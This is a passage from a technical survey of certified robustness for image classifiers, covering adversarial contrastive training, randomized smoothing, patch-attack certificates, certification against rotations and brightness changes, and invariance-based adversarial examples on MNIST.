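Adversarial contrastive training replaces random views with views chosen to raise the contrastive loss. RoCL, for example, uses PGD to find a small change to one view that makes this loss large, then trains the encoder to match the changed view with other views of the same image. This is the min-max problem of adversarial training with the contrastive loss in place of the classification loss, so it needs no labels.

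Petrov and Kwiatkowska briefly fine-tuned MoCo v2 in three such ways, each with a different attack. One attack moved an image's feature vector towards that of another image, one moved it away from its original position, and one raised the contrastive loss of a whole batch. Values in the table are percentages, and clean accuracy is that of a linear classifier on ImageNet.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Attacked image still closest to its original | Impersonation, 3 steps | Impersonation, 50 steps |
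|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 67 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 76.4 |
| trained on attacks towards another image | 60 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 76.2 |
| trained on attacks away from the original | 60 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 71.8 |
| trained on attacks on the contrastive loss | 57 | 64.4 | 15.2 | 71.9 |

The training more than halved the success of a short impersonation attack in the best case, but barely affected a long one. Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that the long attack then has to distort the images in ways a person could notice.

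Some of this robustness carries over to new tasks. In the comparison by Pang and colleagues, an adversarial contrastive method called AdvCL had 83.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.7% under AutoAttack. When pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on STL-10, another set of small photographs, it had 63.5% and 34.7%. It kept 59% of its correct answers under attack on CIFAR-10 and 55% on STL-10. This is a mild test of transfer, since the two datasets share nine of their ten classes.

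All these scores are empirical, but training on adversarial views can also help certification by a vote. Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied randomized smoothing to linear classifiers on their encoders. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.935, the adversarially trained versions had about three times the certified accuracy of plain MoCo v2. They kept the encoder's weights fixed while training the linear classifier. If fine-tuning changes the encoder, its robustness has to be measured or proved again.

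### Combining two guarantees

One way to certify the whole system is to prove something about each part. Suppose the classifier's answer stays the same for every feature vector within distance r of the current one, and the encoder has Lipschitz constant L. A change to the image of size less than

r / L

then cannot alter the answer. With r = 0.6 and L = 1.5, the certified radius is 0.4.

Splitting the two-neuron network after its hidden layer gives 1.25 again, the exact ℓ2 radius.

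REaaS applies this idea to encoders that companies offer as an online service. A client receives feature vectors but not the encoder's weights, so it cannot run a verifier on the whole system. It could use randomized smoothing, but each noisy copy of an image would require another query. REaaS adds a second function to the service, which converts a radius in feature space into a radius in pixel space.

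1. The client sends an image and receives its feature vector.
2. The client certifies its own small classifier around that vector, with CROWN or randomized smoothing, and obtains r.
3. The client sends the image and r to the service.
4. The service searches for the largest pixel radius at which it can prove that the feature vector moves by less than r.

In the last step, the service uses bisection between 0 and 10. For each candidate radius, CROWN computes how far each feature i can fall (L_i) or rise (U_i). The whole vector then moves by at most

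√( sum over i of max(L_i², U_i²) ).

If this is below r, the service tries a larger radius, and otherwise a smaller one. About 14 rounds narrow the answer to within 0.001. Since these bounds hold only near the given image, they can be tighter than a single Lipschitz constant for all inputs. However, the client cannot check them and has to trust the service.

The bounds are useful only if the encoder is easy to bound. Qu and colleagues therefore add the product of the layers' spectral norms, with a small weight, to the MoCo loss. The table gives the average certified ℓ2 radius for encoders pretrained on Tiny ImageNet. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

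| Method | Queries per test image | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoothing the whole system, ordinary MoCo | 100,000 | 0.157 | 0.226 | 0.134 |
| REaaS with smoothing, ordinary MoCo | 2 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| REaaS with smoothing, RoCL | 2 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| REaaS with smoothing, MoCo with the norm penalty | 2 | 0.171 | 0.275 | 0.143 |
| REaaS with CROWN, MoCo with the norm penalty | 2 | 0.138 | 0.258 | 0.090 |
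| smoothing with full access to the encoder | – | 0.188 | 0.302 | 0.151 |

With the penalty, two queries to REaaS give larger radii than 100,000 queries to an ordinary service, and the service's computing time per image falls from about 73 seconds to one. Without the penalty, almost nothing remains of the certificate. RoCL's adversarial views hardly help here, although adversarial views tripled certified accuracy in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's test. This is probably because REaaS has to bound the encoder layer by layer, even when the client smooths its classifier, and adversarially trained networks are hard to bound. Ordinary smoothing only needs the votes.

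The encoder in these tests had only four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it took images of 32 × 32 pixels. CROWN's bounds become looser in deeper networks and in transformers, so the results are weak evidence about the encoders that companies offer.

The radii also depend on image size. When Qu and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64 × 64 and let the service shrink them back, the average radius with CROWN rose from 0.138 to 0.303. Most of that gain comes from measuring the radius on the larger image, where the same change to every pixel has twice the ℓ2 length because there are four times as many pixels.

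### Smoothing a classifier built on an encoder

Randomized smoothing treats the encoder and classifier together as the base classifier, so it doesn't need to bound the encoder. RUSH prepares the encoder for smoothing by adding noise to one of the two views during contrastive pretraining. It then trains a linear classifier on noisy images and classifies each test image by a vote over 64 noisy copies. The noise added to each pixel value is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3.

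Pang and colleagues report that RUSH, with a small ResNet-18, reaches 87.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.8% under PGD at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The second figure would beat the 73.71% of RobustBench's leading network in 2026, but the attack was probably too weak. AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD, yet it left accuracy higher, at 79.5%. Adversarial examples made for a different network, ACL, reduced RUSH's accuracy to 62.3%. A good attack on RUSH should lower its accuracy at least as much as one aimed at another network, so 62.3% is the better upper bound on its robust accuracy. Strong noise can also hide the gradient from an attack, which may explain why accuracy under PGD was 85.0%, only half a point below clean accuracy, when the noise ranged from −0.7 to 0.7.

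Pang and colleagues give no certified radii, and with uniform noise, as with Gaussian noise, the votes alone could certify only a tiny ℓ∞ radius. The noisy copies of an image fill a cube with sides of length 0.6, and shifting every pixel value by the same amount moves the cube. Even if every possible noisy copy of the original image voted for the same class, that class would be guaranteed a majority on the shifted image only if the shift were less than about 0.035/255, because at that shift the two cubes share only half their volume.

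Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, do certify their classifier. Instead of removing the noise with a diffusion model and then classifying the result, they train one encoder to give an image similar feature vectors at different noise levels. Each training pair uses the same image x and the same noise ε at two neighbouring strengths:

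x + t₁ · ε and x + t₂ · ε.

The contrastive loss pulls the feature vectors of this pair together and pushes those of other images away. Because the pairs link neighbouring noise levels in a chain, heavily noised versions of an image should end up near the clean one. A second contrastive loss on ordinary augmented views helps the encoder tell images apart. Without it, the encoder tends to learn trivial features.

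Lei and colleagues then fine-tune the whole network with labels, separately for each smoothing level σ, using the loss from Consistency training. They had difficulty training a vision transformer from scratch with this loss, but training went smoothly after the contrastive stage. At test time, they run only one network, once per noisy copy.

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at several ℓ2 radii. Lei and colleagues measured the times on a single graphics processor. DensePure, the older diffusion method with several denoising steps, here takes a vote over five predictions for each noisy copy. The last row gives Carlini and colleagues' own results.

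| Method | Noisy copies | Time per image | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diffusion model and classifier, rerun by Lei and colleagues | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 76.2 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 |
| DensePure, rerun by Lei and colleagues | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 77.8 | 64.6 | 38.4 | 23.0 | 18.4 |
| consistency model, base size | 10,000 | 6 s | 76.6 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 27.0 |
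| consistency model, base size | 100,000 | 53 s | 76.8 | 63.0 | 45.6 | 34.8 | 28.0 |
| consistency model, deeper | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| diffusion model and BEiT, as published | 10,000 | – | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |

Lei and colleagues claim an average lead of 5.3% over diffusion-based methods, and up to 11.6% at larger radii. These figures do not match their table. Over the six radii they tested, including 2.5, the average lead over the rerun of Carlini and colleagues' method is 3.7 points for the base model with 10,000 copies and 7.5 points for the deeper model with 100,000. The largest lead is 12.0 points. DensePure is slightly ahead of all versions at radii 0 and 0.5, but its lead over the deeper model is only two or three of the 500 test images.

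The choice of baseline matters more, because Lei and colleagues replaced BEiT in their reruns with a classifier the size of their own base model. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it makes the older one look much weaker. Carlini and colleagues' published system beats the deeper consistency model by seven points at radius 0.5 and three points at radius 1, but trails it by two to three points at 1.5 and 2. BEiT is larger and trained on data beyond ImageNet, so neither comparison settles which approach would be better with equal resources.

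On CIFAR-10, the consistency model certified 61.4% of 500 images at radius 0.5, compared with 55.0% for the diffusion baseline. Both of Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers did better, at 65.5% and 63.8%.

The saving in computation is clearer. With 10,000 copies, the base model is about 39 times as fast as the rerun diffusion method and more than 500 times as fast as DensePure. Lei and colleagues report an average speedup of 85 times. But their method requires pretraining an encoder and fine-tuning it for every noise level.

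### Votes over masked views

Test-time augmentation also uses votes over augmented views to improve ordinary accuracy. The classifier labels several crops or flipped copies of an image, and the system combines the answers. Such a vote does not certify robustness to small changes to every pixel, because every view contains part of the change and all the votes could switch at once.

In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels within a small area in any way, as with a sticker on a traffic sign, but not the rest of the image. If each view shows only a small part of the image, most views miss the patch and their votes cannot change, so counting votes can be enough to certify the prediction.

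Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, use vertical bands as views. For a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, each view shows a band 4 pixels wide and hides everything else. One band starts at each column and wraps around the edge if necessary, which gives 32 votes. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most

5 + 4 − 1 = 8

bands. In the worst case, it moves eight votes from the winner to the runner-up and reduces the lead by 16. A vote of 25 to 7 has a lead of 18, so the answer is certified: the worst possible result is 17 to 15. A vote of 24 to 8 could become a tie. The proof covers every position of the patch and involves no random sampling, so it has no failure probability.

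Wider bands show more of the object, but the patch touches more of them. With bands 8 pixels wide, the patch can affect 12 of the 32 votes, so a certificate needs at least 29 votes for one class. Two separate patches of width 5 could affect 16 of the narrow bands, and even a unanimous vote could not be certified. For patches of 5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi report about 57.6% certified accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy.

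PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) hides much less of the image. Its masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever the patch is.

1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and classify the image again with that mask and every possible second mask.
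3. If all the two-mask answers agree with that mask's first answer, return it. If this happens for none of the masks, return the majority answer.

The certificate requires the classifier to be right on the clean image under every pair of masks, including two copies of the same mask. When a mask covers the patch, the attacked image looks the same as the clean image under that mask, so the classifier is right with that mask alone and with any second mask added. The first-round masks therefore cannot all give the same wrong answer. A mask that gives a wrong answer in the first round cannot pass the second, because adding the mask that covers the patch restores the correct answer. If the correct answer was in the minority, the mask that covers the patch passes the second round and PatchCleanser returns its answer. If the correct answer was in the majority, every mask that disagrees fails and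 the majority answer stands.

With 36 masks, a certificate takes 666 runs of the classifier, one for each mask and one for each of the 630 pairs. A prediction without a certificate takes only 36 runs if they all give the same label. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues report 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch that covers 2% of the pixels, roughly 32 × 32 in a 224 × 224 image.

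Neither proof depends on how the classifier was trained, so a self-supervised encoder can supply the features. The encoder has to recognise objects when part of the image is missing. Masked autoencoders might suit this task because they learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images, but good reconstruction does not guarantee that the classifier will label an image correctly under every pair of masks.

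## Certifying rotations, brightness changes and other transformations

Adding 0.1 to every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image leaves the object as easy to recognise as before, but it moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. The smoothing results in the earlier tables only go up to a radius of 2 on that dataset. In the ℓ∞ norm, the shift is 25.5/255, about three times the largest radius commonly used for CIFAR-10. Certifying a larger ball would be a poor solution even if it were possible, because most of the changes in it have nothing to do with brightness and some alter what the image shows.

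Such changes can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) searched for harmful brightness shifts between −0.4 and 0.4 on an ordinary ImageNet network. Its accuracy fell from 74.4% on clean images to 18.4%.

The remedy is to certify over the transformation's few parameters instead of over pixels. Write φ(x, α) for the image x transformed with parameter α, which might be an angle or a brightness shift. A certificate for a range S proves that

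the answer on φ(x, α) equals the answer on x for every α in S.

The perturbation set is a line in the space of images for brightness changes and a curve for rotations. A grid search tests only some angles, but a certificate also has to cover the angles between them.

### Linear bounds on every pixel

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, covers the gaps deterministically.

1. Split the range of angles into small intervals.
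2. For each pixel, find one linear function of the angle that stays at or below the pixel's value throughout the interval, and another that stays at or above it.
3. Pass these functions to a verifier, which carries them through the network as in linear relaxation.
4. If the verifier cannot prove an interval, split it and try again.

DeepG certifies a classifier against rotation by splitting the range of angles into small intervals. Within each interval, it bounds every pixel's value above and below with linear functions of the angle. It fits these lines to the pixel's values at sampled angles, then shifts them outward by a proven limit on how far the value can cross them between samples. A verifier uses the resulting bounds to try to prove that the predicted class stays correct throughout the interval. The full range is certified if this proof succeeds for every interval.

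Keeping track of the transformation's parameter gives a tighter bound for the two-neuron network. Suppose a brightness shift changes the inputs to (b, b), with b between −1 and 1. Then x1 − x2 is always 0, so the second neuron never becomes active. The sum x1 + x2 is 2b, and the upper line for the first neuron is h1 ≤ b + 1. The margin is therefore at least 1.5 − b, which is never below 0.5, the exact minimum. The same relaxation gave −0.5 over the full square. Interval bounds still give −1.5.

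DeepG also does much better than interval bounds on real images. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues list 62.5% certified accuracy for DeepG and 20.2% for interval bounds. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) cite 87.01% for DeepG on MNIST at 30 degrees, taking 35 seconds per image, and 97% with further refinement. But DeepG depends on a verifier, and they note that it does not scale to networks such as a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

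Some transformations need no bounds because they have finitely many results. There are 1,257 ways to shift an image by whole pixels over a distance of at most 20, so a program can try them all. For such shifts on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report 65.0% certified accuracy for enumeration and 80.8% for their own smoothing method. Enumeration is exact for the network it checks, so the difference must come from the networks.

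### Noise on the parameter

Randomized smoothing can also work with the parameter. Instead of adding separate noise to each pixel, the system gives each copy of the image one random brightness shift, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If an attacker has already shifted the image by α, every copy's total shift grows by α. The attack has moved the centre of a one-dimensional bell curve, so the smoothing theorem applies, and the answer stays the same for every shift with

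|α| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is again the probability of the winning class.

For example, noise of 0.3 certifies shifts of up to 0.4 only if Φ⁻¹(p) exceeds 0.4/0.3, so p must exceed about 0.909. With 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, the classifier must assign the class to about 91,200 copies. On ImageNet, this certificate covers changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 155, because the formula does not depend on the number of pixels.

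The argument works because two brightness shifts in a row amount to one larger shift. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if two applications always equal a single application with some other parameter. Gaussian blur qualifies, since the squared widths add up: blurring with width 3 and then with width 4 is the same as blurring once with width 5. Blur cannot be negative, so they draw the random squared width from an exponential distribution. With mean m, an extra blur of α makes any outcome at most e^(α/m) times as likely. The share of wrong votes, 1 − p, therefore stays below one half as long as

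α < m · ln( 1 / (2(1 − p)) ).

At p = 0.99 this is 3.9m, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would certify 2.3m.

Brightness and contrast together are resolvable but harder to handle. If the transformation is e^k(x + b), applying (k1, b1) and then (k2, b2) gives

e^(k1+k2) · (x + b1 + e^(−k1) · b2).

The first contrast change rescales the second brightness shift, so an attacker who alters the contrast also alters the width of the brightness noise. TSS bounds how much this can reduce the vote, then certifies an ellipse of contrast and brightness changes.

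These formulas assume that pixel values may leave the range from 0 to 1, but ordinary image files clip values to that range. Clipped shifts therefore don't compose exactly. For example, raising a value of 0.9 by 0.3 gives 1 after clipping, and then lowering it by 0.3 gives 0.7 instead of the original 0.9.

### Interpolation error

Rotation breaks the composition rule in a similar way. Rotated pixels usually land between grid points, so software fills each grid point with a weighted average of the four nearest values. A half-pixel shift also requires averaging. Shifting the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 to the right by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and a second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single whole-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The ℓ2 distance between the two results, called the interpolation error, is 0.61.

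For rotation, TSS therefore puts the noise on the pixels and not on the angle.

1. Rotate the image by N evenly spaced angles from the range.
2. Certify each rotated image with ordinary Gaussian smoothing, which gives an ℓ2 radius for each.
3. Compute an upper bound M on the distance from any rotation in the range to the nearest of the N images.
4. Certify the range if the same class wins every vote and M is below the smallest radius.

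The certified balls then form a chain that contains the whole curve. Step 3 has to be rigorous, because a rotation outside the chain would have no guarantee. TSS places n finer angles in each gap and, at each one, measures the squared distance from the rotated image to the two neighbouring images. It also computes a Lipschitz constant L for the squared distance as a function of the angle. Between two fine angles, the squared distance can exceed the average of its values at those angles by at most L times the spacing between them. L grows with local colour differences and with a pixel's distance from the centre, because outer pixels move fastest.

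The finer angles take little computation because the program only rotates the image, without taking a vote. For CIFAR-10, with N = 556 and n = 200, computing the bound takes less than two seconds on ten processes. Most of the computation is in the votes, which would take 5.6 million runs of the network at 10,000 noisy copies per angle. TSS reduces this number by ending each vote as soon as its radius is known to exceed M and stopping altogether at the first failure.

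Before classifying, TSS also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. This removes the effect of corners entering or leaving the frame, but discards 21% of a square image.

### Certifying an image that may already be rotated

Fischer and colleagues add noise to the rotation angle and use a second layer of smoothing to account for the interpolation error. They classify each randomly rotated copy by a vote over versions of it with added pixel noise, and that vote must be robust to an ℓ2 change as large as the interpolation error. This takes up to 200 × 10,000 classifier runs for an MNIST image.

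Their work also addresses a problem that certified accuracy on test images does not reveal, which is that a deployed system may receive an image x′ that an attacker has already changed. This does not matter for pixel norms, because if x′ has a certificate of radius r and the original image lies within r of x′, both get the same answer. With rotation, turning x′ back does not restore the original image, so a certificate around x′ need not cover the original.

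The strictest method from Fischer and colleagues, IndivSPT, starts from the transformed image x′, computes an interval for every pixel of every image that could have produced it, and bounds the interpolation error over all of them. On MNIST images that an attack had rotated by up to 10 degrees, it certified that 81% were classified the same way as their originals. A looser method, DistSPT, estimates the error from data, so its certificates hold for most images from the same source or, in another version, for test images whose originals are known. For ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues based this estimate on the worst of a random sample of rotations rather than the worst of all possible rotations. They acknowledge that those certificates formally hold only against random attacks.

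### Transformations without a formula

Zoom blur and pixelation have no convenient rule for composition. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate the transformation and certify the imitation. The network has the form

H( F1(θ) + F2(x) ),

where θ is the transformation's parameter. Since F1(θ) is simply added to the encoded image, two parameters nearly combine by addition inside the network. GSmooth adds noise of size σ1 to the parameter and noise of size σ2 to the inner layer, to cover what does not combine. The certified range is

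Φ⁻¹(p) / M*, with M* = max √( 1/σ1² + D²/σ2² ),

where D measures the departure from exact addition. If D is zero, the range is σ1 · Φ⁻¹(p) again. If D/σ2 equals 1/σ1, it shrinks by a factor of √2.

The imitation also differs from the real transformation. Hao and colleagues prove that if its error is below ε, the certified range is at least 1 − Aε times as long as it would be with no error, where A does not depend on the classifier. The proof needs ε to bound the error for every parameter in the range, and measuring the error on sampled images does not establish such a bound.

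In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) look for one procedure that handles all combinations of resolvable transformations. They bound how quickly the winning class's probability can fall as the parameters change, and add up these bounds along a path from the original image to the transformed one. The predicted class stays the same as long as the total is too small to bring that probability down to one half. For brightness, this again gives σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The procedure also covers gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power. Two gamma corrections combine into one because their powers multiply. In harder cases, the procedure estimates the bounds from random samples and interpolates between grid points. These estimates can be accurate, but they are not proven bounds.

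### What the methods certify

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. The DeepG figures are those that Li and colleagues list, and the DistSPT figures are for test images whose originals are known.

| Transformation and range | Test set | DeepG | DistSPT | TSS | GSmooth | General Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brightness, ±0.4 | ImageNet | – | – | 70.0 | – | 69 |
| brightness and contrast, ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 0.0 (at ±30%) | – | 82.4 | 82.5 | – |
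| gamma correction, 1 to 2 | ImageNet | – | – | – | – | 66 |
| rotation, ±50° | MNIST | – | 82 | 97.4 | 95.7 | – |
| rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 37 | 70.6 | 65.6 | – |
| rotation, ±30° | CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 22 | 63.6 | – | – |
| rotation, ±30° | ImageNet | – | 16 (random attacks) | 30.4 | – | – |
| scaling, ±30% | ImageNet | – | – | 26.4 | – | – |
| zoom blur, up to 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | – | – | – | 44.6 | – |
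| pixelation, up to 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | – | – | – | 45.3 | – |
| rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% and an ℓ2 change of 0.05 | ImageNet | – | – | 26.6 | – | – |

The networks differ from column to column, so the table compares whole systems, not only proofs. In *General Lipschitz*, for example, Korzh and colleagues report certified accuracy of 49% for their method and 28% for TSS on ImageNet shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction. Those shifts are at most about 79 pixels long, and Li and colleagues had already certified 50.0% with TSS for all shifts of up to 100 pixels. At least part of the 21-point lead must therefore come from the choice of network or noise.

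Certifying against brightness changes reduces accuracy only slightly and makes the classifier far more robust. Under the strongest attacks that Li and colleagues tried on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier kept 70.4% accuracy, compared with 18.4% for the ordinary network. For rotation, the two were almost level, at 37.8% and 37.0%. For scaling, the ordinary network did better, with 49.8% against 36.4%. A more thorough search for attacks might lower the ordinary network's score, but the scaling certificate probably still comes with more errors. The likely reason is that it relies on pixel noise, which makes every image harder to classify, whereas the brightness certificate only requires a network that copes with random shifts in brightness.

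### Certified ranges and real photographs

A range of ±30 degrees includes the tilt of most hand-held photographs, but not the 90-degree rotation of a phone turned on its side. Image files store light on a compressed scale, so doubling the exposure raises pixel values by about 37%. By this rough comparison, a contrast range of ±40% covers a doubling of exposure but not a quadrupling, which raises pixel values by about 88%.

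Real conditions also change several things about an image at once, and the certified ranges for combinations are narrower. On ImageNet, TSS certifies 32.8% of the images against a combination of blur with a squared width of up to 10, shifts of up to 10 pixels, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%.

Even within its range, a certificate covers only digital edits of one stored image. When a camera turns or moves, new scenery enters at the edges and the perspective may change, while TSS fills the corners with black after a rotation and the border with a mirror image after a shift. A certificate for 30-degree rotations therefore does not prove that the classifier would recognise a second photograph of the same object, taken at an angle.

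Tests on simulated corruptions give some idea of how classifiers perform outside the certified sets. On pixelated images from CIFAR-10-C, a collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, GSmooth classified 76.7% correctly, compared with 50.9% for AugMix, a training method without certificates. On images with altered brightness, AugMix classified 82.4% correctly and GSmooth 72.1%.

### Changes that a generator can make

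An image generator can supply parameters for changes that are hard to express as a formula, such as changes in a bird's pose or plumage. The generator g turns a list of numbers z, called the latent code, into an image. Adding Gaussian noise to z and classifying the resulting images gives a certificate for all codes within σ · Φ⁻¹(p) of z, by the usual randomized smoothing theorem.

In September 2026, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used such certificates in *Interpretable but Fragile?* to study concept-bottleneck models, which first predict attributes that a person can name, such as wing colour, and then derive the class from them. The researchers compared one such model with an ordinary ResNet-50 on generated images of birds and of ten everyday categories. Besides latent noise, they tested changes to the attributes, using a generator with a switch for each attribute.

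For the second kind of change, the smoothing noise flips each switch with probability ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a switch has its original setting in 90% of the noisy copies, or in 10% if an attacker flips it first. In the worst case, the classifier is right on all the copies with the original setting and on a share t of the others. The correct class keeps its majority after the attacker's flip if 0.1 + 0.9t exceeds one half. So t must exceed 0.444, which means the correct class must win more than 94.4% of the vote before the flip. To withstand two flips, it must win more than 99.4%. With the 1,000 samples that Zhang and colleagues used, even a unanimous vote certifies only one flip at this noise level if there are 200 classes.

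On the bird images, the ordinary network generally had larger latent radii than the concept-bottleneck model. On the images from the ten categories, the two models' radii were nearly identical, probably because almost every vote was unanimous. When a vote is unanimous, the radius in units of σ depends only on the sample size, and here it was about 2.5σ. The study included only images on which both models agreed and treated their shared answer as the correct label, so its accuracy figures do not measure how often either model is right.

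Latent distances have no common scale, either. A change of length 0.05 altered the ordinary network's answer for 27.1% of the bird images, while a change of length 0.8 altered 0.02% of the answers on the ten-category dataset. The two datasets used different generators, and bird species are harder to tell apart, so a radius from one is of little use for judging the other.

The guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce. If the latent code has 512 numbers, those images form a surface of at most 512 dimensions in a space that may have hundreds of thousands. A real photograph will almost never lie exactly on that surface, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to images outside it. The smoothed classifier also takes a latent code as its input, so classifying a photograph would first require finding a code whose image resembles it. Extending the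 certificate to the photograph would then require a pixel-norm certificate large enough to cover the remaining difference between the two images, much as TSS covers the gaps between angles.

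## When a perturbation changes what the image shows

Every certificate so far rests on the premise that all images in the perturbation set have the same true label, which no verifier checks. If x has a certificate for its correct label, o(x), but B(x) contains an image x′ to which people would give a different label, o(x′), the certificate proves that the classifier's answer, f(x′), is wrong.

A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, so a certificate for a 6 over all angles proves that the classifier labels some 9s as 6s. (TSS certifies rotations of up to ±50 degrees on MNIST, well below 180.) Cropping a photograph of a dog on a beach can leave only sand. Shifting every hue by 60 degrees on the colour wheel turns red into yellow, which is harmless when classifying vehicles by type but changes the correct label when classifying cars by colour. Whether the correct label stays the same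 therefore depends on the task as well as the perturbation set.

### Images that change while the answer stays the same

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave these errors a name. An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's answer but not the true label. An invariance-based adversarial example x* does the reverse:

f(x*) = f(x) and o(x*) ≠ o(x).

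To produce such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can turn the list back into the image. The first numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18. A gradient search produced similar images for a standard ResNet-152.

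Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the cross-entropy loss. Training with this loss teaches a network to find features that suffice to predict the labels, but not to use the other features that define a class. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while training the network to make that prediction impossible.

These changes had no size limit, so they do not show that the problem occurs inside the small balls that certificates cover. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) limited the changes to such a ball and reported that networks trained for robustness were more vulnerable to them than undefended ones.

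### Turning one digit into another

The most thorough test is in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020). They used MNIST because no other dataset had networks robust to large changes. For each of 100 random test digits, they built a nearby image of a different digit.

1. Take training images with other labels, and rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to six pixels, shear them and resize them.
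2. Pick the version closest to the test digit.
3. Move every pixel of the test digit towards that version, as far as the ℓ∞ radius allows.

A second attack limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. It groups the pixels that differ strongly into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and uses an image generator to judge which result looks most like the new digit. Successful attacks changed about 26 of 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

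Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original. The pixel-count attack succeeded on 55% of the digits. The ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 21% at radius 0.3, a common radius for MNIST, and on 37% at radius 0.4. Editing by hand raised the two ℓ∞ figures to 26% and 88%. The labellers all agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified digits.

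The table shows how often each of four networks gave the new label to the automatically generated images that had changed people's answers. The first column of figures gives the usual robust accuracy, measured against the original labels. All values are percentages.

| Network | Usual robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, pixel-count attack | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
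| undefended | 0 | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| adversarial training, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 92 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| adversarial training, ℓ2 radius 2 | 1 | 27 | 5 | 19 |
| Binary-ABS | 77 | 47 | 0 | 8 |

The undefended network has the lowest robust accuracy, but it agrees with people most often in every column. The last three columns cover only 55, 21 and 37 images, so small differences between the defences mean little. Binary-ABS rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying. Raising black pixels to 0.4 therefore doesn't change its answer, although a person sees a grey stroke.

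Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at a range of radii, and the networks' agreement with human labels fell as the radius grew. A network trained at 0.2 made more invariance errors at 0.3 than an undefended network, even though its robust accuracy at 0.3 was only 6%. Training with random rotations and shifts helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

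The certified network, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues' 2019 work on CROWN-IBP, had 87% certified accuracy at radius 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, agreement was 12%. The proof is correct, but if the hand-edited digits are typical, at least 75% of the test digits have both a certificate and a neighbour within the radius that shows a different digit. In that case, a classifier that always agreed with people could be certified on only about 12% of the digits at this radius, so a certified accuracy of 87% is a sign of error.

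Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because MNIST's digits are centred and cleanly drawn, so features that do not define a digit can still predict it. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4. A simplified version of Tramèr and colleagues' mathematical model has two features. The first is 1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of the data. A classifier that uses only the second feature is 95% accurate under every change smaller than 1, but changing the first feature by just over 1/2 is enough to reverse the true label.

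### Why no single radius suits every image

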